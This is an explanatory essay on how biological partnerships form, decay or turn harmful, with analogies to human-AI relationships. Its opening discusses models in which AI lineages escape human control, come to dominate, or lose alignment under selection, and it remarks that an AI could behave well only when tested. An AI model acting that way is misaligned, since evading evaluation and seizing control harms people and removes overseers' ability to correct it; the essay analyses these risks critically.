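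The levels always change in the direction that raises an overall score. Safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and room for AI to develop add to the score, and conflict lowers it. Chakraborty proves that the system settles at a single stable point if the forces that restrain it, including governance, are stronger than the mutual reinforcement between humans and AI.

Much of this follows from how Chakraborty set up the equations. They treat governance as a restraining force, so it stabilizes the system, as expected. The model has no competing lineages, so no AI system in it can gain by taking human help and giving nothing back. Stability also doesn't show that people benefit, since a system can settle at a point where they do badly.

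The measure of reciprocity compares what AI supplies with what people need, and what people supply with what AI needs, then averages the two results. A relationship in which AI got exactly what it needed and people got nothing useful would therefore still score about half the maximum. The measure also compares only the mix of goods, so a small amount of the right help scores nearly as well as a large amount.

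Chakraborty also simulated a simpler version with four variables: human viability, AI development, governance and conflict. With normal governance, an index of coexistence reached 0.991. Without governance it was 0.320, and an index of AI domination rose from 0 to 0.452. Excessive governance prevented domination, but it held back AI development and left the coexistence index at 0.352.

The outcome also depended on the initial levels of AI development and governance. Of 1,225 combinations, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7 percent to a lasting state with little benefit. Domination occurred mostly when AI started at a high level of development. Because the simulated system can settle in several different states, the proof of a single stable point does not apply to it.

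Chakraborty assumes that institutions can keep the relationship reciprocal and studies what happens when they are too weak or too strong, while Lo and Zhao ask whether people would keep doing the work that such institutions require. A tax-funded public body that checked AI could solve Lo and Zhao's free-rider problem, because everyone who benefited would share the cost. Their model has no such body and treats checking as a trait that people inherit, although in practice companies, evaluators and governments do much of this work.

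### How well the assumptions hold

Lo and Zhao's conclusions depend on natural selection acting on AI lineages. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss researchers' disagreement over how far it does. The model also leaves out the companies that decide which systems to build and release.

The thresholds depend heavily on whether instances of one lineage act independently. Lo and Zhao assume that they do, so some can be aligned while others are not. But copies of a model share weights and may all behave alike. If they do, the lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full alignment or none. With a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, selection would then favour alignment only if targeting accuracy were at least about 99.4 percent, even without self-restoration. With perfect targeting, self-restoration at 0.6 percent of human capacity would be enough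 to end alignment, compared with 20.4 percent when instances act independently.

Most of the results also assume that the aligned share of AI has already reached the level that selection favours. Lo and Zhao simulated how long this would take after human control ended, with 50 AI generations to each human one. In three cases, the typical time was between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, or roughly 300 to 1,100 years. The average aligned share stayed at 0.87 or higher during the first human generation, although the eventual shares were between 0.20 and 0.48. Good behaviour by AI in the first decades would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave in the long run.

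AI might adapt much faster than this. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares selection alone with two other processes: learning that passes to the next generation, and a search in which AI agents generate and test variants of themselves. Selection can take arbitrarily long when the best behaviour starts out rare. Effective learning removes that delay, and self-directed search is faster still. But if the agents test their variants against the wrong target, more searching brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Faster adaptation would thus make it more realistic to assume that AI is already at its favoured share, but it would not make the favoured behaviour any better for people.

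The link between AI's behaviour and the size of the human population is also uncertain. The model assumes that a useful service raises population growth, yet birth rates in many countries have fallen as living standards rose.

Neither model is fitted to data. Chakraborty's simulations show how invented equations behave, and the variables would need to be defined in a way that researchers could measure. Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of assumed values. Without self-restoration or rewards, the favoured share exceeded the share people needed in only 2.4 percent of them. Rewards worth 20 percent of normal output raised this to 36.4 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose, so they are not estimates of humanity's chances. The shock probability is especially hard to estimate, because there is no historical record of failures that destroyed every instance of an AI lineage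 without anyone restoring it.

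## Laboratory experiments on cooperation between species

Models show that inheritance and sanctions could favour helpful partners, and experiments can test whether they do so in living organisms. Researchers change one feature of a partnership, such as how a symbiont reaches new hosts, and keep other conditions the same. Some have also followed new partnerships from the beginning, which is almost never possible in nature.

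### Inherited and infectious partners

A virus that infects bacteria can spread vertically, from a bacterium to its offspring, or horizontally, by leaving one bacterium and invading another. Models predict that vertical transmission makes parasites milder. Bull, Molineux and Rice tested this prediction in 1991 by creating conditions that favoured vertical transmission. The science writer Carl Zimmer reports that the viruses became much milder within a few dozen generations.

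Sachs and Wilcox (2005), in *A shift to parasitism in the jellyfish symbiont Symbiodinium microadriaticum*, started with an already helpful partner, the algae that live inside upside-down jellyfish and feed them. Young jellyfish usually pick up these algae from the seawater. Sachs and Wilcox had the algae pass only from parent to offspring in one treatment and spread between unrelated jellyfish in the other. The algae that spread between unrelated jellyfish evolved into parasites. They multiplied faster inside their hosts and left them at a higher rate, while the hosts grew and reproduced less.

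Algae in the sea also spread by infection, so it is puzzling that they haven't all become parasites. Sachs and Wilcox found a trade-off between the algae's harm to their hosts and the algae's fitness, which may limit how harmful they become.

Not every experiment has fitted the prediction. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* (2016) reports an experiment that varied how much a virus relied on horizontal and vertical transmission. Viruses with few or moderate opportunities to spread horizontally were more harmful than those that spread only horizontally. In PeerJ's *Review History*, a referee found the results difficult to interpret. One possible explanation was that the vertically transmitted viruses were more beneficial to the bacteria they had evolved with than to other bacteria.

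Commercial AI systems spread among unrelated users, as the algae did in the infectious treatment. If the comparison holds, any pressure on these systems to serve each user well would have to come from something other than inheritance, such as users' ability to reward good systems and abandon bad ones.

### Rewards and sanctions

Rhizobia are bacteria that live in nodules, which are small swellings on the roots of legumes. They fix nitrogen, converting it from a gas into a form the plant can use. Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues (2003), in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism*, turned helpful rhizobia on soybeans into cheats without altering their genes. They replaced the air around whole plants, half of a root system or individual nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so the rhizobia had no nitrogen gas to convert.

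The rhizobia that could not fix nitrogen had about 50 percent less reproductive success. Measurements suggested that the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. The tests on single nodules matter because several strains of rhizobia can live on one plant. If the plant could only cut off all its nodules together, rhizobia that fixed nitrogen would suffer as much as those that did not, and so would gain no advantage. Later experiments with peas and alfalfa also found sanctions. In these, half of each root system was in normal air and half in the argon mixture.

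The soybean experiment measured the penalty for cheating but not the energy a cheat would save, so it does not show whether the penalty is large enough to favour helpers. Chen, Raisin and colleagues (2025), in *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, used both argon and mutant rhizobia with a defective nitrogen-fixing enzyme. They found that the plant, a relative of alfalfa, responded to cheats by suppressing functions that support the symbiosis and activating its defences.

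Because rhizobia cannot plan, experiments on these bacteria cannot show how well sanctions would work against an AI system that could recognize when people were testing it and behave well only during the tests.

Both partners can also enforce cooperation. Kiers and colleagues (2011) reported that plants sent more carbon to the root fungi that supplied more phosphorus, while the fungi sent more phosphorus to the roots that supplied more carbon. In *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality*, Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019) found that fungi also moved phosphorus through their networks from rich patches to poor ones, which gives them some influence over where they trade.

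Two-way enforcement does not guarantee that each partner gets what it needs. A shaded plant with little carbon to offer might receive less phosphorus even if it needed just as much. These experiments also do not show that the partnership would collapse without partner choice. The model by Grasso and colleagues produced stable trade between plants and fungi without it.

### Amoebae that came to need their parasites

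*The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) describes how rod-shaped bacteria infected some amoebae in the biologist Kwang Jeon's laboratory in the 1960s. The infection killed some of the amoebae, and the survivors were smaller, grew more slowly and were more sensitive to starvation. After Jeon had kept growing them for five years without selecting for cooperation, the infected amoebae grew normally, although they carried as many bacteria as before.

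Jeon's infected amoebae had become unable to live without the bacteria they carried. When Jeon exchanged nuclei between infected amoebae and their uninfected ancestors, the nuclei from the infected line could not survive without the bacteria. Lorch and Jeon (1980), in *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, removed the bacteria by growing infected amoebae at 26.5°C, and the amoebae could no longer survive. Injecting new bacteria could save them at first, but a longer period without bacteria caused irreversible changes.

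Jeon and Jeon (2004) reported in *Gene switching in Amoeba proteus caused by endosymbiotic bacteria* that newly infected amoebae came to depend on the bacteria within 18 months, or about 200 cell generations. Each amoeba in the established line carried about 42,000 bacteria. Ahn and Park (1985) infected other amoebae with bacteria from this line and found that these amoebae were already dependent after 50 days.

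In *Evidence for Simbiont-induced Alteration of a Host's Gene Expression*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (1997) found that amoebae infected with bacteria had permanently stopped making their usual form of the enzyme SAM synthetase. The amoebae still had about half the normal enzyme activity, so they must have had another source. Jeon and Jeon later found that the bacteria had changed which of the host's own genes for this enzyme were active. The amoebae may therefore have been making a substitute themselves. If so, the loss of the original enzyme would not fully explain why they died without the bacteria.

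Sørensen and colleagues call the outcome a mutualism, but whether the amoebae benefit depends on the comparison. Infected amoebae do better than those that have lost their bacteria, which die. But there is no sign that they do better than amoebae that were never infected, since five years of evolution only restored normal growth. The amoebae may therefore have come to depend on the bacteria without ever gaining from the infection.

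The same distinction between dependence and benefit applies to AI. If a hospital's staff can no longer plan their shifts when its AI system fails, the hospital depends on the system. To find out whether the hospital has benefited, researchers would need to compare it with similar hospitals that never adopted the system, or with its own performance before adoption.

Helpful partners may often have begun as parasites, so a harmful start does not rule out a good outcome. Sørensen and colleagues cite a study that used family trees of bacteria to infer the origins of 42 beneficial symbionts. It inferred that 32 had originated as parasites and nine as mutualists, with one unclear.

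### A partnership that needed outside selection

In *Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, Giger, Ernst and colleagues (2024) deliberately created a partnership by injecting bacteria into young fungi with a fine hollow needle. They then selected for the partnership, whereas Jeon had not chosen which amoebae would reproduce.

The researchers first tried the common gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which multiplied rapidly and formed dense clumps. The fungus built internal walls around the clumps, and the researchers found no *E. coli* in its spores. They then took a bacterium that lives naturally inside some strains of the same fungal species and injected it into a strain that normally has no such partner. This bacterium spread through the fungus without apparent harm and reached a few of its spores.

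At first, only 6.3 percent of spores with bacteria germinated, compared with 63 percent of those without. Giger and colleagues used a cell-sorting machine to pick out the spores that contained bacteria, divided them into ten lines and grew each new generation only from such spores. Each round of growth took about six days. After seven rounds, they ran three more with the three best lines and a mixture of the other seven.

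By the tenth round, 75 percent of spores with bacteria germinated, about the same share as among spores without bacteria. The share of all spores that both carried bacteria and could germinate had risen from about 0.0006 percent to an average of 14 percent. Evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria, which probably helped them germinate.

To find out which partner had adapted, the researchers paired evolved fungi with the original bacteria. About 88 percent of the resulting spores germinated, compared with 39 percent when both partners were unevolved. This result and genetic sequencing both indicated that the host fungus had adapted to its new bacterial partner. Sequencing detected nine common mutations in the fungus and none in the bacteria, although the method could have missed some larger changes.

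Even so, the fungus had not evolved to need the bacteria. When Giger and colleagues stopped sorting the spores, the evolved partnership lasted only four or five rounds. In the original pairing, the share of spores carrying bacteria had fallen below one in 100,000 within a single round. The bacteria were still a burden, because spores that carried them germinated later and survived less well in storage. After about a month in storage, fewer than 5 percent of the spores with bacteria germinated, while bacteria-free spores did about as well as before.

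The bacteria gave the fungus a new ability, because together they made rhizoxin, a toxin that helps natural hosts fend off amoebae and worms. In the wild, this might have made up for the burden of hosting the bacteria, but in the laboratory the partnership lasted because a machine removed the competition. An employer that hired only people who used AI could similarly sustain the partnership between workers and AI whether or not it helped the workers.

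In the related experiment *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium* (2025), the relationship shifted from antagonism to commensalism, so harm can fade without the partnership becoming a mutualism. These experiments followed only the early stages of new partnerships, and ten rounds of selection cannot show how the relationship would change over thousands of generations.

### When only one partner gains

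Some partnerships that look mutualistic may benefit only one side. The single-celled organism *Paramecium bursaria* carries green algae inside its cell. The algae supply sugar made by photosynthesis, and the host supplies nitrogen. In many strains, researchers can separate the two and measure how fast each grows alone.

Sørensen and colleagues report that in the dark, the host grows more slowly with algae than without them, but in bright light it benefits greatly from them. The algae grow faster alone at every light level. Inside the host they receive too little nitrogen, and the host limits their numbers in a way that increases what it gains from the exchange. If darkness stops the algae from supplying sugar, the host eventually digests or expels them. In some strains neither partner can live without the other, so the algae depend on a host that probably slows their growth.

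The comparison may be too favourable to life outside the host, because free-living algae in a pond face dangers that algae in a flask do not. Living inside a host might protect them from viruses or strong sunlight, but the host can also be a danger. Sørensen and colleagues describe a model by Law and Dieckmann in which a host captures members of another species, which can defend themselves only by using resources they need for reproduction. If defence uses enough of these resources, the captured species leaves more descendants inside the host than outside, although it would do best if the host did not exist.

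Another five-year experiment gives some support to the idea that leaving a partnership can become harder. Nakajima and colleagues kept algae, *E. coli* and a single-celled predator together without adding food. Some algae evolved to live inside the predator and released more sugar than their ancestors had. Other algae adapted to life outside and outcompeted any that escaped. But neither this experiment nor Jeon's compared different conditions, so they cannot show which conditions caused the partnerships to form.

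For people, too, the effect of AI depends on the alternative. A translator might have to use AI to keep up with competitors who use it. The translator would then earn more with AI than without it, but could still earn less than before any translators had it.

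## Genome evidence: functions lost to a partner

The oldest laboratory partnerships are only a few decades old, but genomes contain evidence of partnerships that have lasted millions of years, including which functions one species lost while another supplied them.

Mutations constantly damage genes. Selection normally removes the damage, because an organism with a broken copy of a useful gene leaves fewer descendants. But if a partner supplies what the gene provided, an organism with a broken copy does just as well, and selection no longer preserves the gene. Tapeworms, for example, have no digestive tract and absorb food from the host's gut through their skin. An organism that has lost such a gene needs its partner, much as a person who has forgotten a skill may need the machine that now does the task.

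### How genomes record a loss

Biologists detect lost genes by comparing related species. If one branch of a family lacks a gene that its relatives carry, the simplest explanation is often that the common ancestor had the gene and the branch lost it. A gene missing from the whole branch probably disappeared before the branch divided, and a gene missing from only some members probably disappeared later. Broken genes that remain in the genome indicate recent losses. The bacterium that causes leprosy, which lives inside human cells, has more than 1,000 broken genes, including remnants of genes for respiration, according to *Interactions in the microbiome* (2013).

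Bacteria also pick up genes from unrelated species, which can make a gene gained in one branch look like a gene lost in another. Hesse and O'Brien (2024), in *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities*, warn that poor-quality genomes and unknown biochemical pathways can make species look more dependent than they are.

Nearly all known genomes come from lineages that survived. A species that lost a vital gene and then lost its partner died out, usually without leaving a genome to study. Surviving partnerships therefore cannot show how often dependence ends in extinction.

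### The Black Queen hypothesis

In *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012) explain when losing a gene can also be an advantage. The name refers to the queen of spades, the card that players usually try to avoid in Hearts. The hypothesis concerns functions that are essential to a community, use up resources and are leaky, meaning that neighbours unavoidably receive some of the benefit. An organism that stops performing such a function saves resources and relies on what leaks from others. In this process, called Black Queen dynamics, selection favours the loss until producers become so scarce that the shortage outweighs the saving.

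The benefit of the loss, B, is the fraction of a scarce resource that a cell saves. For a cell that cannot grow without the function, the cost, C, is the fraction by which the supply from its surroundings falls short of its needs:

B = (QA − QM)/QA

C = (kM − k)/kM

Here QA is the amount of the resource the ancestor needs, and QM is the amount the mutant needs. The mutant receives the function at rate k and needs it at rate kM to grow at full speed. The mutant spreads when B is greater than C.

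Suppose that removing a poison takes 2 percent of a cell's iron, so B is 0.02. Suppose also that a community of only producers would remove the poison ten times as fast as necessary, and that producers can always protect themselves. If 12 percent of cells are producers, they supply 120 percent of what the others need. The losers have no shortage, so they grow about 2 percent faster than the producers and become more common. If only 9 percent are producers, the supply is 90 percent of the need and C is 0.10, so the losers do about 8 percent worse. The two types balance at 9.8 percent producers, where B and C are both 0.02.

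If the function took 20 percent of a cell's iron, the population would balance at 8 percent producers, and cells that had lost the function would have a fifth of their need unmet. The more of a cell's resources a function uses, the greater the shortage must be before selection stops favouring its loss.

When unrelated species supply enough of a product, lineages that have lost the ability to make it can completely replace their ancestors. Morris and colleagues suggest that the remaining producers may simply be the species slowest to lose that ability. Hesse and O'Brien therefore object to calling such help cooperation. Elephant dung feeds dung beetles, but elephants did not evolve to produce it for the beetles' benefit.

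Experiments with the gut bacterium *E. coli* support the predicted balance. In *Coexistence of evolving bacteria stabilized by a shared Black Queen function*, Morris, Papoulis and Lenski (2014) started with cells carrying an added gene for an enzyme that removes hydrogen peroxide. In a medium without peroxide, cells that lost the gene outcompeted those that kept it. In a medium with peroxide, both types persisted for at least 1,200 generations in three separate populations. The producers evolved to remove more peroxide using fewer resources, and the cells without the gene continued to depend on them.

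AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, but their lineages never had the ability to make either. Their present dependence therefore did not arise through Black Queen dynamics.

### An ocean bacterium without catalase

Morris and colleagues developed the hypothesis to explain *Prochlorococcus*, an ocean bacterium and the most abundant photosynthetic organism on Earth. It lacks catalase, an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight produces peroxide in seawater, and peroxide passes easily through cell membranes. When other microbes destroy the peroxide inside their own cells, more flows in from the water, which also protects their neighbours.

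Morris, Johnson and colleagues (2011) filtered the microbes out of surface water from 11 places in the Atlantic and Pacific and put the water in sunlight (*Dependence of the Cyanobacterium Prochlorococcus on Hydrogen Peroxide Scavenging Microbes for Growth*). Within 24 hours, hydrogen peroxide rose from about 0.1 micromolar to an average of 0.8, a concentration that killed *Prochlorococcus* in the laboratory. The researchers also let a helper bacterium, *Alteromonas*, clear the peroxide from growth medium and then took the bacterium out. *Prochlorococcus* grew well in that medium, but not after they put the peroxide back.

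None of the *Prochlorococcus* genomes available in 2012 contained the catalase gene, but most genomes of its relative *Synechococcus* did, so their common ancestor probably had it. Without the gene, *Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2 percent less iron per cell. Morris and colleagues calculated that with even this small advantage, a mutant could spread through 99 percent of a world population of 10²⁵ cells in less than 125 years, if the cells divided once a day and other organisms kept peroxide low.

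*Alteromonas* and similar bacteria feed on carbon compounds that *Prochlorococcus* makes by photosynthesis, so they may benefit from the arrangement, which could make it a mutualism. But Calfee, Bowden and Zinser (2025), in *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, found that competitors also protect *Prochlorococcus*. They added peroxide in steps over a day to imitate the effect of sunlight. More than 99.9 percent of *Prochlorococcus* died when it was alone, but roughly a tenth survived alongside *Synechococcus* or tiny algae. With *Alteromonas*, the peroxide caused no deaths.

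How much the competitors matter in the ocean depends on how many microbes there can remove peroxide. Under one estimate of the number of helper bacteria, the bacteria removed most of the peroxide. With a tenth as many helper bacteria, *Synechococcus* and the algae removed more than half. But if only a tenth of these competitors had the necessary enzymes, the bacteria again removed most of it.

Calfee and colleagues point out that the competitors lose both by using scarce nutrients to make the enzymes and by removing peroxide, which helps a more numerous competitor survive. They must remove peroxide to protect themselves, so they cannot withhold this help the way a legume can withhold oxygen from unhelpful bacteria.

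*Prochlorococcus* depends on its helpers for more than peroxide removal. Lu, Plummer and colleagues (2026), in *Vesicle-associated exudates from Alteromonas enhance growth and survival of Prochlorococcus*, studied cultures dense enough to clear peroxide by themselves. These cultures still reached higher densities in a medium where *Alteromonas* had grown. *Alteromonas* had released proteins and tiny membrane-bound packets into the medium, and heating this material removed most of its benefit.

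It is less certain that selection shrank the rest of the *Prochlorococcus* genome. Sun and Blanchard (2014), in *Strong Genome-Wide Selection Early in the Evolution of Prochlorococcus*, compared 18 genomes of *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus* and concluded that most of the reduction happened soon after the two groups separated, when selection was strong. Zhang, Hellweger and Luo (2024), in *Genome reduction occurred in early Prochlorococcus*, argue that the population was unusually small at that time. In a small population, chance can remove genes that selection would have preserved in a large one, so the absence of a gene does not by itself show which process removed it.

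### When losing a function fails or leads to a new one

A cell that loses a function may not benefit if its neighbours leak too little of the product it can no longer make. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities*, Ramesh, Fara and colleagues (2026) placed *E. coli* mutants that could not make one amino acid among normal cells. The mutants lived on what their neighbours leaked and took about three hours to double in number, compared with one hour for normal cells. When the researchers added the amino acid, the mutants grew about 7 percent faster than normal cells, so losing the gene did save resources, but the neighbours leaked too little for the mutants to benefit. Mutants in clusters grew even more slowly because they used up one another's supply.

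In *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies*, Zomorrodi and Segrè (2017) simulated the metabolism of *E. coli*. For each amino acid, they found a level of leakage above which non-producing mutants took over and the community collapsed, because producers no longer kept enough of the benefit for themselves to persist.

Black Queen dynamics can also help new functions evolve. A new function often begins when a cell duplicates a gene, leaving a spare copy that can mutate without harm. Bacteria tend to lose these duplicates quickly. But if some cells supply a shared product, all the other cells' copies of the gene for it become spare.

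Takeuchi, Fullmer and colleagues (2024), in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis*, simulated how cells that share an essential product evolve a new function. Each gene was four binary digits: 0000 made the product, and 1111 performed the new function. When making the product moderately reduced a cell's fitness, the new function could spread several times faster if cells shared the product than if they didn't. When making it greatly reduced fitness, sharing slowed the spread. Cells that had deleted the gene could not evolve the new function from it, but producers kept giving rise to new nonproducers, many of which still had the gene in altered form.

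### Decay in inherited symbionts

Chance plays a larger part in gene loss when a symbiont lives inside its host. Aphids drink plant sap, which contains too little of several amino acids that animals cannot make. The bacterium *Buchnera* makes these amino acids inside special aphid cells, and aphid mothers have passed the bacterium to their offspring for more than 100 million years. *Buchnera* has about 600 genes, while its relative *E. coli* has more than 4,000.

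*Buchnera* could do without many of its genes because the aphid cell provides a stable, nutrient-rich environment. But a young aphid inherits only a small sample of its mother's bacteria, so a harmful mutation can become common by chance, a process called genetic drift. *Buchnera* can also almost never acquire intact genes from other bacteria, so damage accumulates, an effect called Muller's ratchet.

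Martínez-Cano, Reyes-Prieto and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes*, conclude that selection directly favoured small genomes in free-living bacteria, while chance played a larger role in symbionts. They add that selection may also contribute early in symbiosis.

Laboratory populations can lose genes through drift or selection. Morris and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers restarted *Salmonella* populations from a single cell each day, and drift caused massive gene loss, much of it harmful. In another experiment, about five million *E. coli* cells founded each day's population. The same group of genes disappeared independently in 12 populations, and losing them raised fitness by about 1 percent.

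Even in inherited symbionts, selection can preserve functions that the host needs. *Buchnera* has kept most of its genes for making the amino acids that aphids lack, although it has lost many that helped only itself. Vertical transmission favours keeping such functions, as it does in the fungus that young ant queens carry.

Selection can even preserve a function that the host also performs. Water ferns of the genus *Azolla* inherit a photosynthetic bacterium that supplies them with nitrogen. *Selection Maintains Photosynthesis in a Symbiotic Cyanobacterium Despite Redundancy* (2025) reports that drift has caused damage throughout the bacterium's genome, but that strong selection has preserved its genes for capturing light, although the fern photosynthesizes too.

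### Replacing a decayed symbiont

A symbiont that has lost many genes may eventually fail to provide what its host needs. In the cedar aphid *Cinara cedri*, the bacterium *Buchnera* can carry out only the first steps in making the amino acid tryptophan, and a second bacterium does the rest, so the aphid now needs both. In some other aphids, a fungus has replaced *Buchnera*. Fungi have also replaced an ancient bacterial symbiont in several Japanese cicadas, and the closest relatives of these fungi are parasites of cicadas.

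A replacement symbiont from outside usually has a larger genome, so it can restore functions the old one had lost. But once it passes only from mother to offspring, its genome starts to decay too. Grain weevils acquired their present bacterium fairly recently, and its genome is still large but contains many broken genes.

When an insect replaces its old symbiont, the symbiont goes extinct because it can no longer live outside the insect. The insect's dependence does not protect the symbiont, since the insect needs the nutrients and can get them from another source. AI systems that relied on people for repairs could likewise switch to robots.

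### How a bacterium became the mitochondrion

Mitochondria are more closely integrated with their hosts than *Buchnera* is. Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms descend from a cell that acquired a bacterium, probably between 1.5 and 2 billion years ago, and that bacterium became the mitochondrion. The host was an archaeon, a type of single-celled organism distinct from bacteria. The biologist Lynn Margulis revived the idea of a bacterial origin in 1967, and genetic evidence later confirmed it. Mitochondria still have their own DNA and make some proteins with machinery like that of bacteria.

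Biologists do not know how the partnership began. The host may have swallowed the bacterium as food, or the bacterium may have invaded it as a parasite. *Endosymbiosis before eukaryotes* (2020) describes another possibility, in which the two lived in the same community of microbes and fed on each other's products. Black Queen dynamics could then have made them dependent on each other before one lived inside the other.

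Human mitochondria have only 37 genes, 13 of which code for proteins. Their bacterial ancestor probably had thousands. Many disappeared, and others moved to the nucleus, which contains most of the cell's DNA.

A gene can move when a mitochondrion breaks open and a piece of its DNA enters the nucleus. The copy is useful only if the cell can read it and deliver its protein to the mitochondria, usually with a short tag on the protein. Once the copy works, the mitochondrial gene is redundant and can disappear. Transfer in the other direction is much rarer. A cell usually has many mitochondria and can survive one bursting, but damage to its only nucleus would probably be fatal.

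Genes in the nucleus encode more than 1,000 proteins that human mitochondria use. Some of these genes came from the bacterium, while others came from the host or evolved later.

Some genes may have stayed in the mitochondria because their proteins repel water so strongly that they would be difficult to import. Another possible explanation is that keeping the genes nearby lets each mitochondrion adjust its own energy production. The mitochondria of malaria parasites have only three protein-coding genes, so thirteen is not the minimum.

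The host cell also controls how mitochondria reproduce. In animals, proteins encoded in the nucleus copy the mitochondrial DNA and form rings that pinch a mitochondrion in two. Cells can digest damaged mitochondria, which works somewhat like a sanction.

Hosts can occasionally survive without mitochondria. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism from the gut of a chinchilla, has none. It gets energy without oxygen, and its ancestors apparently acquired bacterial genes that took over the last essential task of their mitochondria.

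### Conflict inside the cell

Host control has not ended all conflict. In yeast, some mitochondrial DNA has lost genes needed for respiration but is copied more readily than intact DNA. It can take over a line of cells even though it slows their growth.

In many plants, certain mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making working pollen. Suppose an ordinary plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fertilizes another 100 on other plants. A male-sterile plant makes no pollen and uses the saved resources to produce 110 seeds. Most plants pass on mitochondria only through seeds, so mitochondria that cause male sterility reach 110 offspring instead of 100 and spread. Nuclear genes pass through both seeds and pollen, so in a male-sterile plant they reach only 110 offspring instead of 200.

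Selection therefore favours nuclear genes that restore pollen production, and many plant species have them. Where such genes are common, male sterility may stay hidden until a cross with another population separates the mitochondrial gene from the nuclear gene that suppresses it.

Plant breeders use male sterility to produce hybrid seed without removing the pollen-bearing parts by hand. By 1970 most maize in the United States had the same type of mitochondria that cause male sterility, which also made the plants vulnerable to a strain of leaf fungus. The resulting epidemic destroyed about 15 percent of the national crop.

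### Who gained from the merger

The bacterial lineage that became mitochondria has been very successful in numbers, with hundreds or thousands of copies of mitochondrial DNA in many human cells. To judge whether joining a host explains this success, we should compare the lineage with relatives that never joined one, as with Jeon's amoebae. SAR11, a group of free-living ocean bacteria, is among the most numerous organisms on Earth and belongs to the alphaproteobacteria, the broad group most closely related to mitochondria. The ancestors of mitochondria might therefore have left a vast number of descendants without joining a host.

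How much the host gained is also uncertain. Some biologists argue that only mitochondria could supply enough energy for large, complex cells, which plants and animals are made of. Others calculate that the extra energy made much less difference.

Now that mitochondria and their hosts are parts of one organism, it makes much less sense to ask which of them gains. A mitochondrion can leave descendants only through its host's cells, so most changes that help the organism reproduce also help its mitochondria. The question still makes sense where mitochondrial and nuclear genes pass to offspring by different routes. In male-sterile plants, for example, mitochondrial genes gain at the expense of nuclear ones.

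Bacteria and mitochondria probably have no welfare, so their history offers no evidence about how well humans would live if they became parts of a larger evolutionary individual.

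## Field and clinical evidence: mutualisms that become harmful when conditions change

A mutualism can turn harmful within a few years, or even days, whereas mitochondria took more than a billion years to reach their present state. Biologists call a mutualism context-dependent when its net effect changes from benefit to harm as conditions change. For example, ants that guard a tree and eat its sugar may give it a net benefit only where large animals browse on it.

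A mutualism can become harmful because the partners respond to new conditions without changing genetically, or because one partner evolves to help less. An immediate response may disappear when the old conditions return, but an evolved change lasts until selection reverses it. To tell the two apart, researchers bring partners from different places into the same conditions. If one group still helps less, the difference is probably inherited.

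### Acacias without large herbivores

The whistling-thorn acacia of East Africa houses ants in hollow, swollen thorns and feeds them nectar from glands near its leaves. The ants attack animals that browse on the tree. Palmer (2008), in *Breakdown of an Ant-Plant Mutualism Follows the Loss of Large Herbivores*, tested what happens to this exchange when the browsers are gone. At a site in Kenya, fences had kept wild herbivores heavier than 15 kilograms out of six four-hectare plots since 1995. In 2005 Palmer compared these plots with six that had stayed open.

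Trees behind the fences had fewer swollen thorns and, in most cases, fewer active nectar glands. They were already decades old when the fences went up, so they had adjusted to the absence of browsing animals within their lifetimes, without evolution.

Four ant species compete for the trees. The most common, *Crematogaster mimosae*, raises its young in the thorns, drinks the nectar and defends the tree aggressively. Behind the fences, its colonies were 47 percent smaller, and its share of the trees was more than 30 percent lower. The remaining colonies were also worse partners. They responded half as strongly when researchers disturbed the tree, and they tended sap-sucking insects on 19 percent of branches, compared with 10 percent in the open plots.

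Its competitor *C. sjostedti* rarely visits the nectar glands and nests in holes that beetle larvae bore in the wood, so it lost little when the trees produced less. It doubled its share of the trees and became the most common ant. Eight years of records on more than 1,750 trees showed that those with *C. sjostedti* grew more slowly than those with other ants and died at twice the rate. The ant also encourages the beetles. Eighteen months after Palmer removed it from some trees, beetle attacks on them were 77 percent lower.

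Keeping out the animals that eat acacias therefore probably harmed the trees. The evidence is partly indirect because *C. sjostedti* might settle on trees that are already weak, but the removal experiment shows that it causes some of the damage. After ten years, the density of trees in the size class that Palmer studied still did not differ significantly between fenced and open plots.

The nectar and thorns sustained a defence against browsers, which the fenced trees no longer needed, but they also kept a helpful ant strong enough to exclude a harmful one. An employer that stops hiring junior staff because AI can do their work might make a similar mistake, if doing that work also taught people to do senior jobs.

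The value of guard ants varies by region too. *Limited ant co-occurrence and defensive mutualism in Acacia plants* reports that in a West African reserve, elephants broke as many branches on acacias with ants as on acacias without them. The reserve has fewer ant species than East African savannas, and it burns every year.

### Clover and its bacteria after decades of fertilizer

Fertilizer supplies the nitrogen that clover otherwise gets from rhizobia, the bacteria in its root nodules. In *Long-term nitrogen addition causes the evolution of less-cooperative mutualists*, Weese, Heath and colleagues (2015) asked whether years of fertilizer had changed the rhizobia.

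The University of Illinois' *Long-term nitrogen fertilizer use disrupts plant-microbe mutualisms* describes an experiment with rhizobia from six fields in Michigan. Each field had one plot that had received nitrogen for more than two decades and one that had never received any. Researchers isolated rhizobia from both plots and gave them to plants in a greenhouse. Plants with bacteria from the fertilized plots produced 17 to 30 percent less biomass and significantly less chlorophyll than plants with bacteria from the unfertilized plots. Because both groups of bacteria were now living in the same conditions, this points to an inherited difference. It does not show that the bacteria from the fertilized plots had become parasites, since the plants were compared with plants that had better rhizobia, not with plants that had none.

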